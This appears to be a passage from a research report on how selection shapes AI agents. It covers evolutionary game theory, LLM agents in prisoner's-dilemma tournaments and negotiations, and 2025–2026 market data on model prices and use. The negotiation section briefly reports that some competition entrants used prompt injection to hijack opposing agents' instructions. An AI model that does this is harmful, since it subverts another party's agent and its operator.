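Selection may not have caused these changes. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If Claude tends to write a more generous strategy each time it revises one, giving would increase even if survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility and say they did not rule it out. There is some sign of selection, since survivors were more generous than the discarded agents in six generations of the best Claude run and two generations of the best GPT-4o run. A control that discarded six agents at random each generation would show how much giving changes without selection. This comparison is necessary because the control in the arithmetic experiment appeared to drift, by enough to matter if the drift was real.

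In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated game, then simulated populations of 12 players until one type had replaced the others. The simulation copied types without rewriting them, which makes chance easier to account for, because without selection a type's probability of taking over would equal its initial share of the population. When each type began with a third of the population, aggressive strategies took over in only 2–27% of simulations, depending on the model and prompt, so selection worked against them. When they began with two-thirds and random errors sometimes changed players' moves, they took over in 52–77%, with some results below and some above the 67% expected by chance.

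Other follow-ups had different results on whether cooperation lasts. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* evolved the strategy prompts of 50 GPT-4o agents for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted, but its stability depended on which agents could interact and on the language of the prompts. In *CoopEval* (2026), by contrast, more cooperative models such as GPT-4o disappeared as the population adapted, and everyone's payoffs fell. A model that cooperates in one game may therefore lose out in another, or not cooperate there.

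Group size also seems to matter. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated users who copy whichever agents earn the most. In large groups, selfish agents came to dominate in all three games tested, leaving the group as a whole badly off. In groups of four, competition between groups partly restored cooperation in two of the games. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, either of which could slow the spread of selfish agents among real users.

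## Does the more capable agent win a direct contest?

In the arithmetic market, an agent's earnings depended only on its own answers. When agents negotiate or play games against each other, their earnings also depend on what their opponents do. A more capable agent may be able to predict an opponent and exploit it. But some opponents are too simple to outwit, and others do better because the capable agent can predict them.

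### Arms races

An agent that succeeds at an ordinary task 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points. Contests have no such limit, because they get harder as rivals improve. If all chess players became stronger, each would still have as much to gain from being stronger than the others. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

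Robson (2003), in *The evolution of rationality and the Red Queen*, modelled a direct contest as a repeated zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. One player knows something its opponents don't, and players remember only a limited number of past rounds. A player whose memory is sufficiently better than the established level has an advantage, which doesn't shrink as that level rises. In *Complex Evolutionary Systems and the Red Queen* (2005), Robson suggests that such an arms race may have produced human intelligence.

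An arms race can still stop. If each improvement in memory takes more resources than the last but brings the same advantage, eventually another won't be worth making.

### Simple players who survive

Stahl (1991), in *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, asked whether evolution would produce the extremely intelligent players that game theory usually assumes. In his model, "dumb" players always use one fixed strategy. Smart players work out a response to the population, and smarter ones also anticipate what less smart players will do. Players multiply according to their payoffs. If the population settles into a stable pattern of play, both dumb and smart players survive. A player that inherits the best strategy earns exactly as much as one that works it out, or in Stahl's words, "being right is just as good as being smart". If being smarter also takes more resources, there is a limit to how smart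 the surviving players can be.

This result depends on the right fixed strategy being in the population from the start, so someone must already have found it, by luck or by thinking. Selection may not remove every bad strategy. *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) gives an example in which a strategy that is not a best response to any population survives alongside players who optimise.

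How much reasoning helps also depends on the game. Mohlin (2009), in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, classified players by how many steps they reason. Type 0 chooses at random, type 1 chooses the best response to type 0, type 2 chooses the best response to a mixture of types 0 and 1, and so on. If two players only need to make the same choice, such as which side of the road to drive on, every type above 0 chooses the same side, so players gain nothing by reasoning further.

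Reasoning helps most in games like the Traveller's Dilemma. Two players each name a sum of money, and both receive the lower sum, plus a bonus for the player who named it and minus a penalty for the other. The best response to $100 is $99, the best response to $99 is $98, and so on, so a player does best by thinking one step further than the opponent. In this game the most sophisticated types take over, provided that players can't tell how sophisticated their opponents are. If they can, less sophisticated types may survive, partly because two equally sophisticated players who recognise each other will both name the lowest sum allowed. Accounting for the effort of reasoning, which Mohlin left out, would further help the simpler types. The published version, *Evolution of theories of mind* (2012), also found that simpler types survive beside more sophisticated ones under plausible conditions.

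### The advantage of commitment

A small bargaining game shows how a simple player can compete with one that reasons. Two agents have $8 to divide, and each can either insist on $6 or accommodate the other.

| | Opponent holds out | Opponent accommodates |
|---|---|---|
| Agent holds out | $0 | $6 |
| Agent accommodates | $2 | $4 |

If half the population always holds out and half always accommodates, both types earn $3 on average. A reasoning agent that knows these proportions, but can't tell which type it is facing, also earns $3 whatever it does. If reasoning costs 3 cents a game and agents multiply in proportion to earnings, the number of reasoners relative to the others falls by about 1% each generation and halves in about 70 generations. Reasoners earn more than the average only when the population isn't evenly split. If 60% of agents held out, for example, a reasoner would accommodate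 and earn $2.80, while the average agent earned $2.56.

Now suppose reasoning agents can recognise their opponents. They hold out against accommodating agents and give way to committed ones, so while they are rare they earn $4 on average, and they spread. Accommodating agents get only $2 from each reasoner and eventually disappear. When two reasoners meet, each holds out half the time, and they earn $3 on average. If x is the share of agents that always hold out, then

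committed agent's earnings = 6(1 − x)

reasoning agent's earnings = 2x + 3(1 − x) = 3 − x

Committed agents and reasoners earn the same amount, $2.40 each, when committed agents make up 60% of the population. Everyone then earns less than before the reasoners arrived. If reasoning costs 10 cents, the committed share rises to 62% and everyone's earnings fall to $2.28. Even if two reasoners always split the money evenly, committed agents would still make up half the population.

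Whenever the two types meet, the committed agent gets $6 and the reasoner gets $2. The reasoner is right to accept, since holding out would leave it with nothing, but its good sense benefits its opponent. The commitment works only if the other side knows about it and believes it. A system prompt that forbids an agent to accept less than $6 won't help if the other side doesn't know about it and holds out too.

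### Games that keep changing

A fixed strategy is much less useful if the game keeps changing. Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2014) considered a world where the number of possible games keeps growing, and compared players that learn each game through repeated exposure with players that know what their opponents want. Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, argue that players who can learn others' preferences have a clear advantage in such a world, even if this ability has a small drawback, because they can apply what they learn about an opponent to games that neither has played before. *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind* reports that simple rules such as copying the opponent's last move did very badly in simulated tournaments where the game varied.

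Stahl had anticipated this objection. A simple player could inherit a separate response for each game, but with two options per game there are 1,024 possible sets of responses to ten games and more than a million to twenty, so evolution is unlikely to try them all. Stahl replied that sorting games into rough categories might be enough. In games with two options, a player might only need to recognise whether the first option is always better, the second is always better, or neither is. The advantage of reasoning therefore depends on whether new games differ in ways that a rough rule misses.

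### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against each other repeatedly. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns more in a single round, but the other player may retaliate in later rounds.

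Tit-for-tat, the shortest program entered, won Axelrod's first tournament, which had 14 entries. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit-for-tat won again, although many of its rivals were far more elaborate.

Tit-for-tat can't outscore its opponent in any match, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. Over 200 rounds against a program that always defects, it loses 204 points to 199. But two copies of tit-for-tat earn 600 points each, while two programs that always defect earn 200 each. Axelrod ranked programs by total points, so tit-for-tat could still win the tournament.

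Tit for Tat isn't the best program against every set of opponents. Axelrod found that a more forgiving version, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. Someone entered that version in the second, where other programs exploited its slowness to retaliate and it finished well down the rankings.

### Evolving networks in social dilemmas

People designed Axelrod's programs, but McNally, Brown and Jackson let strategies evolve in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (2012). Each of the 50 players was a small neural network that received both players' last payoffs and produced a probability of cooperating. Mutations could add or remove nodes, up to ten for computation and ten for memory. A network with no nodes either always cooperated or always defected. A network's fitness was its average payoff minus a penalty for its number of nodes,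 so larger networks could spread only if they made better decisions.

The researchers ran ten populations for 50,000 generations in each of two games, the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, both players benefit if either cooperates, so the worst outcome is when neither does. In each generation, the researchers measured selection for intelligence as the covariance between fitness and network size, as in the Price equation.

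In the prisoner's dilemma, selection for larger networks was strongest while cooperation was becoming more common, because larger networks could cooperate with cooperators and defend themselves against defectors. Once nearly all networks cooperated, those that cooperated unconditionally could spread, since they needed no nodes. They were easy to exploit, so defectors spread next, and the cycle could begin again. Intelligence was therefore most useful while the population was changing, as reasoning was in the bargaining game.

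McNally and colleagues also found evidence of an arms race. In the snowdrift game, selection for larger networks was stronger when more players used conditional strategies such as tit-for-tat, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.24. In the prisoner's dilemma, this was true only when at least half of all moves were cooperative. Below that level, the correlations were slightly negative. A network's size, counted in nodes, measures how complex its behaviour could be, but a large network may still play badly.

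Deliberation may also be most useful for finding exceptions to a good habit. Mosleh and Rand (2018), in *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, found that selection favoured either players who always defected and never deliberated, or players who cooperated by default and deliberated only to find occasions when defecting would benefit them more.

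### Language models against simple programs

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments like Axelrod's, in which language models made almost 32,000 decisions. Most tournaments began with two copies each of ten classic programs, one OpenAI model and one Google model. Every agent played every other in each of five phases, and those that scored well had more copies in the next phase. The tournaments used two basic models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and two advanced ones, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

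The tournaments differed in the chance, q, that a match would end after each round. A player facing tit-for-tat earns an average of 3/q points per match if it always cooperates and 5 + (1 − q)/q if it always defects, so cooperating earns more when q is below 50%. At 10%, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 14. The scores are 12 and 8 at 25%, and 4 and 5.3 at 75%.

| Tournament | Copies of OpenAI's model at the end | Copies of Google's model at the end | Most common type at the end |
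|---|---|---|---|
| Basic models, 10% | 2 | 2 | Win-stay, lose-shift (6) |
| Basic models, 25% | 2 | 2 | Tit-for-tat (3) |
| Advanced models, 10% | 3 | 2 | Bayesian program (7) |
| Advanced models, 25% | 2 | 2 | None (no type changed) |
| Advanced models, 75% | 0 | 16 | Gemini 2.5 Flash (16) |

The advanced models scored more points per round than the basic ones, but in the matched tournaments only OpenAI's gained an extra copy as a result. The simple programs did at least as well in the longer games. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 points and otherwise switches. The Bayesian program estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best response. It can do nothing else, and it costs almost nothing to run compared with a language model. Payne and Alloui-Cros did not deduct the cost of inference from the models' scores. Doing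 so would have widened the simple programs' lead.

When games were very short, Gemini cooperated in only 2% of its moves and multiplied, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% and died out. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini mentioned the 75% chance that the game would end, then cooperated anyway to build trust. The two advanced models were of roughly the same tier, so general capability doesn't explain the difference. No basic model played in this condition, so we can't tell whether one would have adapted as Gemini did. The only other survivor was a version of tit-for-tat that defects first. The line-up had no program that always defects, but such a program would probably have done about as well as Gemini without any reasoning.

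Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the 25% condition as remarkably stable, but some of this stability may come from rounding. Each type had to have a whole number of copies, so a type with two copies generally kept two if it scored between about 87% and 112% of the average. They also ran each condition only once, so chance may account for differences of one or two copies.

In a final tournament, three language models faced the Bayesian program and a program that moved at random, starting with four copies of each. Gemini and the Bayesian program each finished with six copies, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku with five and GPT-4o mini with three. Claude was the most forgiving, cooperating 63% of the time immediately after an opponent exploited it. Forgiveness was less dangerous here because every model cooperated in more than 90% of its moves.

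Newer models can write better aggressive strategies if they revise them. In Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment, described earlier, aggressive strategies usually lost out when all types started out equally common. Results were almost the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so using a newer model didn't by itself help aggressive strategies. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies, the aggressive ones earned 91% as much as the cooperative ones, up from about 61%. When they also started as two-thirds of the population, they took over in 59% of simulations instead of 12%. Each model's strategies played only against others written by the same model, so the experiment didn't test models directly against each other.

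### Strong and weak negotiators

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), language models bargained over prices as buyers and sellers, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The reasoning model o3 did best overall, and models with more parameters got larger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. Changing the seller model affected the outcome more than changing the buyer model.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations over the quantity and price of an order. The buyer knew more about demand than the seller did. Ignoring the cost of delay, the strongest models achieved 98.9% of the total profit available, and the weakest group achieved 91.0%. In 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, one side accepted a contract that lost it money, while the strongest models never accepted such a contract.

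Capability had less effect on how the two sides divided the profit. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2%. That difference is worth $2.70 on a deal with $100 of profit to share, which could easily cover the cost of the extra inference. But when both sides used GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 41.9%. The buyer's share therefore falls slightly if both sides upgrade, and falls further if only the seller does. This is the Red Queen effect, though stronger models partly offset it by wasting less of the profit.

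When models from different companies bargained, the more capable one often did not get the larger share. Alibaba's most capable Qwen model kept only 27% of the profit when selling to other companies' models, while Google's kept 48%. Liang and Xu found that a model's provider predicted the split better than its capability did. How patient the operators told each agent to be mattered even more, accounting for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced in the split. Both sides knew these settings, so patience worked much like the visible commitment in the bargaining game, and an operator can change it for free.

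Liang and Xu also describe Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded Anthropic employees' belongings. More capable agents got higher prices when selling and paid lower ones when buying. All the agents were versions of Claude, so the result is consistent with capability mattering most between otherwise similar models.

Models can also miss strategic facts that seem obvious. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested negotiations in which both sides could accept any price between $225,000 and $235,000, and varied which side had better alternatives or more time. Most models made extreme opening offers whichever side was stronger. With GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, the price reached the seller's maximum in four of six scenarios. A model can get a good price by refusing to move, even if it doesn't understand the situation.

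The clearest evidence about manner comes from a competition led by MIT researchers. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) asked 253 people to write prompts for negotiating agents, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between the agents. (Liang and Xu give a later total of 182,812.) Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini, so only the instructions differed. The researchers used another model to score each prompt's warmth, meaning how much it emphasised friendliness and empathy, and they also measured dominance.

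Warm agents reached agreement more often than cold agents but claimed less for themselves when they did. Dominant agents claimed more. In negotiations over several issues, such as a lease or a job offer, warm agents still earned more overall because fewer of their talks failed. For example, an agent that reaches a deal in 90% of its negotiations and earns $45 from each deal would average $40.50 per negotiation, while one that reaches a deal in 70% and earns $55 from each would average $38.50.

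The winning agent combined careful preparation with methods specific to AI, such as having the model reason step by step. Some entrants also found it useful to send messages that hijack the other agent's instructions, a technique called prompt injection. Warm agents left a better impression on their opponents, but the round-robin format gave them no way to turn that into repeat business. If clients could choose whom to deal with, warmth might help more.

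### What kind of contest rewards capability?

Capability helps most in zero-sum contests. Committing to a move in advance has no value there, because no outcome is bad for both players, so neither can threaten the other with one, and an opponent that knows the move can only benefit. Capable agents also have an advantage in new games, where nobody has yet found the right fixed rule for others to copy. As a game becomes familiar, a simple program may do just as well.

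A longer contest can help or hurt the more capable agent. In a zero-sum contest, it gives the better player more time to learn how its opponent behaves and reduces the effect of luck. But if both players can gain from cooperating, a longer contest makes it more valuable to be trustworthy, which even a program as simple as tit-for-tat can be. An agent that is slightly better at exploiting opponents may then win more matches but finish with a lower total score.

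## Do buyers choose the most capable models?

Most AI agents compete for customers and never negotiate or play games against each other. Customers' choices determine how many copies of a model run and how much money its developer has for the next one. In 2025 customers mostly chose closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, although open-weight models with similar test scores cost about 90% less. In 2026 cheaper models came to do much more of the work, though their share of the money was probably much smaller than their share of the work.

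### Where the figures come from

AI companies rarely publish how much people use each of their models. OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one account, publishes each model's prices and the number of tokens it processes. A token is about three quarters of a word.

For *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) collected these figures from the website and archived copies of it. Their price data go back to July 2023, and their analysis of use begins in January 2025. They measured capability with an index from the firm Artificial Analysis that combines eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and other skills. The index covered only 49% of the models, but those models processed 87% of the tokens. They also checked many of their results against records from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service with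 more large, established customers. A later version, published under the same title in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026), uses only the OpenRouter data.

OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that it handles just under 1% of the market for language-model inference. Its customers are mostly app developers, many of them at start-ups, and programming makes up nearly half of recent use. They can change models with little effort, so they probably switch more readily than a bank with a one-year contract. The figures leave out people who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and people who run open-weight models on their own machines, so they could understate the use of either closed or open-weight models.

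Discounts add another bias. Developers sometimes offer a model free or cheaply for a few weeks, which attracts use that may not last. OpenRouter also charges people less if they let it classify their prompts by topic, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Figures on what people use each model for may therefore overrepresent people who care about price.

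### Similar scores at very different prices

Demirer and colleagues compared the natural logarithm of each model's price with its capability score and other features. Among models with the same score, the log price was about 2 lower for open-weight models than for closed ones. If a closed model cost $1 per million tokens, its open-weight counterpart would therefore cost about 13.5 cents, or 86.5% less. The abstract rounds this difference to 90%.

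Despite this, open-weight models had only a minority of OpenRouter's tokens. Demirer and colleagues say in their introduction that the share was consistently below 30%, but they later describe it rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falling back to 25% by December. The 30% ceiling therefore looks wrong for part of the year. Aubakirova and colleagues put the share at about a third in late 2025.

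Nagle and Yue found that closed models accounted for 80% of tokens on average and more than 95% of revenue. The revenue share follows from the token share, because closed models cost about six times as much per token. If a given number of tokens costs $1 from an open model and $6 from a closed one, closed models earn 0.8 × $6 = $4.80 for every 0.2 × $1 = $0.20 that open models earn, or 96% of the total.

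Closed models scored only about 10% higher on important benchmarks, and the best open models usually caught up within three to six months. Nagle and Yue looked for cases where people used a closed model even though a cheaper open one scored higher. If all these users had switched, average prices would have fallen by more than 70%. If the same held across the whole market, customers would have saved an estimated $24.8 billion in 2025.

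The $24.8 billion estimate assumes that buyers got nothing else for their money, and it extrapolates from less than 1% of the market. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that prices and benchmark scores leave out much of what buyers may want. The figure is better read as a rough estimate of what buyers pay for unmeasured qualities plus what they lose through habit or lack of information.

Benchmark scores are also imperfect measures of capability. A model may have seen some of the questions in training, and the best models now score too similarly on older tests to be told apart. A one-point gain at 20 may not matter as much as a one-point gain at 60. A model with a high average can also be unreliable, as in the business tasks described earlier.

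Prices per token can also be a poor guide to the price of a job. If an open model is 87% cheaper per token than another model but uses three times as many tokens for the same job, it is only about 60% cheaper per job. It also appears three times as popular in OpenRouter's token-based rankings when both models do the same number of jobs.

### Which work goes to capable models?

The break-even calculation earlier in the report predicts that people will pay for capability where it prevents expensive mistakes. In late 2025, people used the most capable models for programming, with an average score of 51, followed by science, with 47. Models used for trivia averaged 37 and those used for translation 32, and the models used for role-play were also well below the frontier. These differences fit the prediction fairly well, since a mistake in a program can take hours to find, while a dull line in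 a role-playing game does little harm.

Demirer and colleagues attribute high prices to high stakes, but legal work doesn't seem to fit this explanation. Mistakes in legal work can be very expensive, yet people paid an average of only 16 cents per million input tokens for it, compared with 17 cents for translation and $1.40 for search engine optimisation, which means making web pages rank higher in search results. Perhaps legal users mainly need a model that can read long documents cheaply, or perhaps a few large customers account for much of the category.

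Across all types of work in December 2025, the median token came from a model that scored 44, while the best available model scored more than 70. At most about a tenth of tokens came from models scoring above 60. Most demand on Azure was also for models well below the best available. Demirer and colleagues conclude that for many purposes the extra capability of frontier models does not justify their price, which leaves room for mid-tier models to compete.

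The median token's score had risen from 30 in January, but this doesn't show that buyers favoured the more capable models on offer. The model behind the median token was only slightly better than the median model released in the previous six months, which scored a little over 40. Much of the increase would have happened if buyers had replaced old models with new ones without paying much attention to capability. In the Price equation, that part belongs to the copying term rather than to selection, because it came from developers improving the models.

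The prices people paid are better evidence that they wanted more capability. The lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. Anyone satisfied with that level could have cut their bill to almost nothing. Yet the average price per token stayed roughly constant through 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. Buyers were using the savings to move to better models. This argument is explicit in the journal version, in a passage that asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

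### Leading models don't last long

The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 processed about 60% of its tokens. The same ten processed about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February. The leading company also changed. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, Google's passed 40% by midyear, and Elon Musk's xAI gained rapidly from late August.

Some of this turnover was between models from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Anthropic kept the users who left the older model.

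xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap and fast programming model, won a very large share within a week of its release in August. xAI subsidised its price and made deals with programming apps, one of which offered the model free. Use of the other leading models continued on its earlier course, so the new model seems to have attracted extra work instead of taking it from rivals. Its success depended partly on distribution, and its ranking says little about whether programmers thought it was the best model.

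### What else buyers may be paying for

Speed is the easiest of the unmeasured qualities to separate from capability, because several companies often host the same open-weight model. Demirer and colleagues found that about 14% of hosts produced text more than five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model, and that faster hosts tended to charge more. Some buyers may therefore pay more for an equally capable model because they need faster responses.

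Trust probably matters too. Demirer and colleagues mention brand reputation, privacy and customer support as possible reasons to prefer a closed model, and Nagle and Yue add reluctance to use foreign models. A hospital that doesn't want to send patient records abroad might sensibly reject a Chinese company's service, however cheap it is. It could avoid this by running the same model on an American host, but only if it knew that was possible.

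On Azure, slightly more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others gave one model more than 90% of their work. Habit and integration may explain some of this. A firm that has written its prompts and tests around one model has to redo some of that work if it switches, so it could reasonably stay with a slightly worse one. But a firm that had compared every model and chosen the best one for its needs would look the same in these data. Azure also offered few popular models apart from OpenAI's at the time.

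### How much do buyers respond to price?

Economists measure buyers' sensitivity to price with price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. A small price cut increases total spending if elasticity is above 1 and reduces it if elasticity is below 1. Estimates for language models vary widely, mainly because they measure different choices.

Demirer and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of 1.11 from daily prices at companies hosting the same open-weight model. A host that cut its price by 10% would process about 12% more tokens and earn about 1% more revenue. But customers can easily switch hosts and keep the same model, so a price cut across the whole market should have a smaller effect. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many customers, partly by price, so some of the response may not reflect buyers' decisions.

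*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis, covers August 2025 to February 2026. Individual models' prices hardly ever changed, so Lisk grouped models by company and tier and tracked each group's average price. The estimated price elasticity was 0.78, but it rose to 1.10 under a different assumption about total market size.

Lisk's finding that buyers rarely switched between open and closed models was more stable. When the price of one group of models rose by 10%, use of another group of the same type, open or closed, rose by about 1.3%, while use of a group of the other type rose by less than 0.1%. This would explain how closed models could remain so expensive, since they competed mainly with other closed models.

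A large discount can produce a much bigger response. OpenAI temporarily cut the prices of two models in the summer of 2026. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of the mid-tier model Terra rose 5.6-fold and use of the cheaper Luna rose 13.8-fold, while use of the more expensive Sol, which kept its usual price, rose by only a tenth. Most of the gain in share came from other companies' models. Nearly a third of the people who tried a discounted model kept using it afterwards. OpenRouter earns a fee on sales and has an interest in showing that discounts work, but a 13.8-fold increase is hard to explain any other way.

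### The turn to cheaper models in 2026

In the spring of 2026, some companies encouraged employees to use as many tokens as possible, a practice called "tokenmaxxing". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that an engineer paid $500,000 a year should use $250,000 worth of tokens. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how this ended, with Amazon and Meta shutting down their internal token-use rankings in May, Microsoft cancelling subscriptions to Anthropic's programming agent, and other companies starting to give employees a mid-tier model by default.

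Roytburg's figures come from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. The average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. Frontier models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the lower prices partly to developers' price cuts and partly to customers choosing simpler models.

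OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% after its launch. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI also released new versions of Sol and Luna that halved costs for its largest business customers. On the same day, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it says costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5. Between the start of August and early September, the average price businesses paid fell by 38% for OpenAI's models, to 48 cents, and by 22% for Anthropic's, to 90 cents. Kharazian thinks Anthropic probably still has some power to charge more, though less than before.

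Open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, gained even more. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports data from Vercel, whose AI Gateway, like OpenRouter, gives developers access to many models. Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* covers American companies on OpenRouter, and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) covers all OpenRouter users.

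| Source | Period | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | December 2025 | Open-weight models' share of tokens on OpenRouter | 25% |
| Wallstreetcn | July 2026 | Chinese models' share of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter | About 58% |
| Kitson | August 2026 | Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel | 56% |
| Roytburg | September 2026 | Share of businesses on Ramp that use open-weight or Chinese models | 3.6% |
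| Yicai Global | Week to 22 November 2026 | Chinese models' share of tokens on OpenRouter | At least 53% |

The last figure is a minimum, because it seems to include only the six Chinese models among the nine most used. One of them, a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, processed 31% of all tokens on the platform. The three American models in the top nine processed 9%, and models outside the top nine processed 38%.

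The 58% from OpenRouter and the 3.6% from Ramp both describe American businesses, but OpenRouter counts tokens, so a few heavy users can dominate its figure, while Ramp counts every company once. For example, 许, in *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*, reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its work from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek in June and expected to save millions of dollars within months. Ramp may also miss some use of open-weight models, such as when a company pays for one through its bill from a large cloud service. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all existing measures of open models' use "incredibly imprecise", so the direction of change is more certain than any of these percentages.

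Cheap models can gain share even if most buyers keep using expensive ones. OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in that week of November 2026, about 29 times as many as in the same week a year earlier. If every customer from 2025 had kept doing the same work with the same models, that work would make up only about 3% of the new total. Much of the change in share must therefore come from new work, such as jobs that were previously too expensive to give to an AI model. That would also explain how Chinese models could rise even though Lisk found that buyers seldom switch between open and closed models. Ramp's figures and Lindy's decision suggest that some existing customers also moved to cheaper models.

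Buyers can switch to a cheaper model without losing capability. DeepSeek says its V4.1 Flash beats its previous flagship on several benchmarks. A buyer who moved from a frontier model to a mid-tier one in 2026 may have got a better model than the frontier model of a year earlier. Buyers could therefore be selecting against the most capable models available while developers' improvements continue to raise average capability. The 2026 market figures don't include capability scores, so they can't show how large either effect was.

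### Shares of tokens and shares of revenue

Paid token use on OpenRouter rose 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026, but spending rose only 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). The average price per token therefore fell by 83%. In 2025, customers had kept the average price steady by moving to better models as prices fell. In 2026, they used much more of the savings to buy extra tokens. OpenRouter's own measure of price elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. In the last four weeks of the period, token use rose by 39% while spending hardly changed.

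The ranking by spending also differs from the ranking by tokens. Chinese models held the top four places by tokens in late November, but Yicai Global reports that their developers struggle to earn income from this traffic, and that foreign rivals remain strong where customers pay for valuable tasks. On 30 November, OpenRouter customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). Neither company had a model in the top four by tokens the week before.

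Chinese models' share of spending could be much smaller than their share of tokens. If they process 53% of tokens and all other models cost six times as much per token, the difference that Nagle and Yue found between closed and open models in 2025, Chinese models would receive roughly 16% of spending. Their real share is probably higher, because some of the other models are also cheap or free.

Token counts are a better guide to how many copies of a model are running, while revenue is a better guide to who can pay for a successor. The two measures also differed in the earlier example of a market with a few valuable tasks and many cheap ones. On Ramp, the top 1% of spenders provide about 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, so a small number of companies have most of the influence over which expensive models survive.

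The link between use and income is even weaker for open-weight models, because customers pay whichever company hosts the model. A model can therefore spread widely while its developer earns little, as long as someone else pays to train the next version.

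## Can cheap, narrow agents replace general ones?

Most of the cheaper models that gained users in 2026 are still general models, which will attempt almost any task. Some researchers expect developers to build agents from small models that each do one narrow job. Selection would then favour models that are narrow as well as cheap, and few buyers would need a frontier model.

### The case for small models

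*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents use only a fraction of what a large model can do. An agent calls its model many times per task, perhaps to interpret the request, choose a tool and fill in a form. Most of these calls are repetitive and need an answer in one exact format. A developer could therefore record the calls, sort them into groups, and fine-tune a small model for each group on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. A small model here means one that runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

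According to Belcak and colleagues, a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion, a figure they took from other publications. They also estimate that small models could handle about 60% of the calls in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company; 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows; and 70% in Cradle, which operates other programs using images of the screen. They based these estimates on their own judgement of what each agent uses its model for, and did not test them by replacing any calls. The researchers work at the chipmaker Nvidia, which makes two of the families of small models they recommend.

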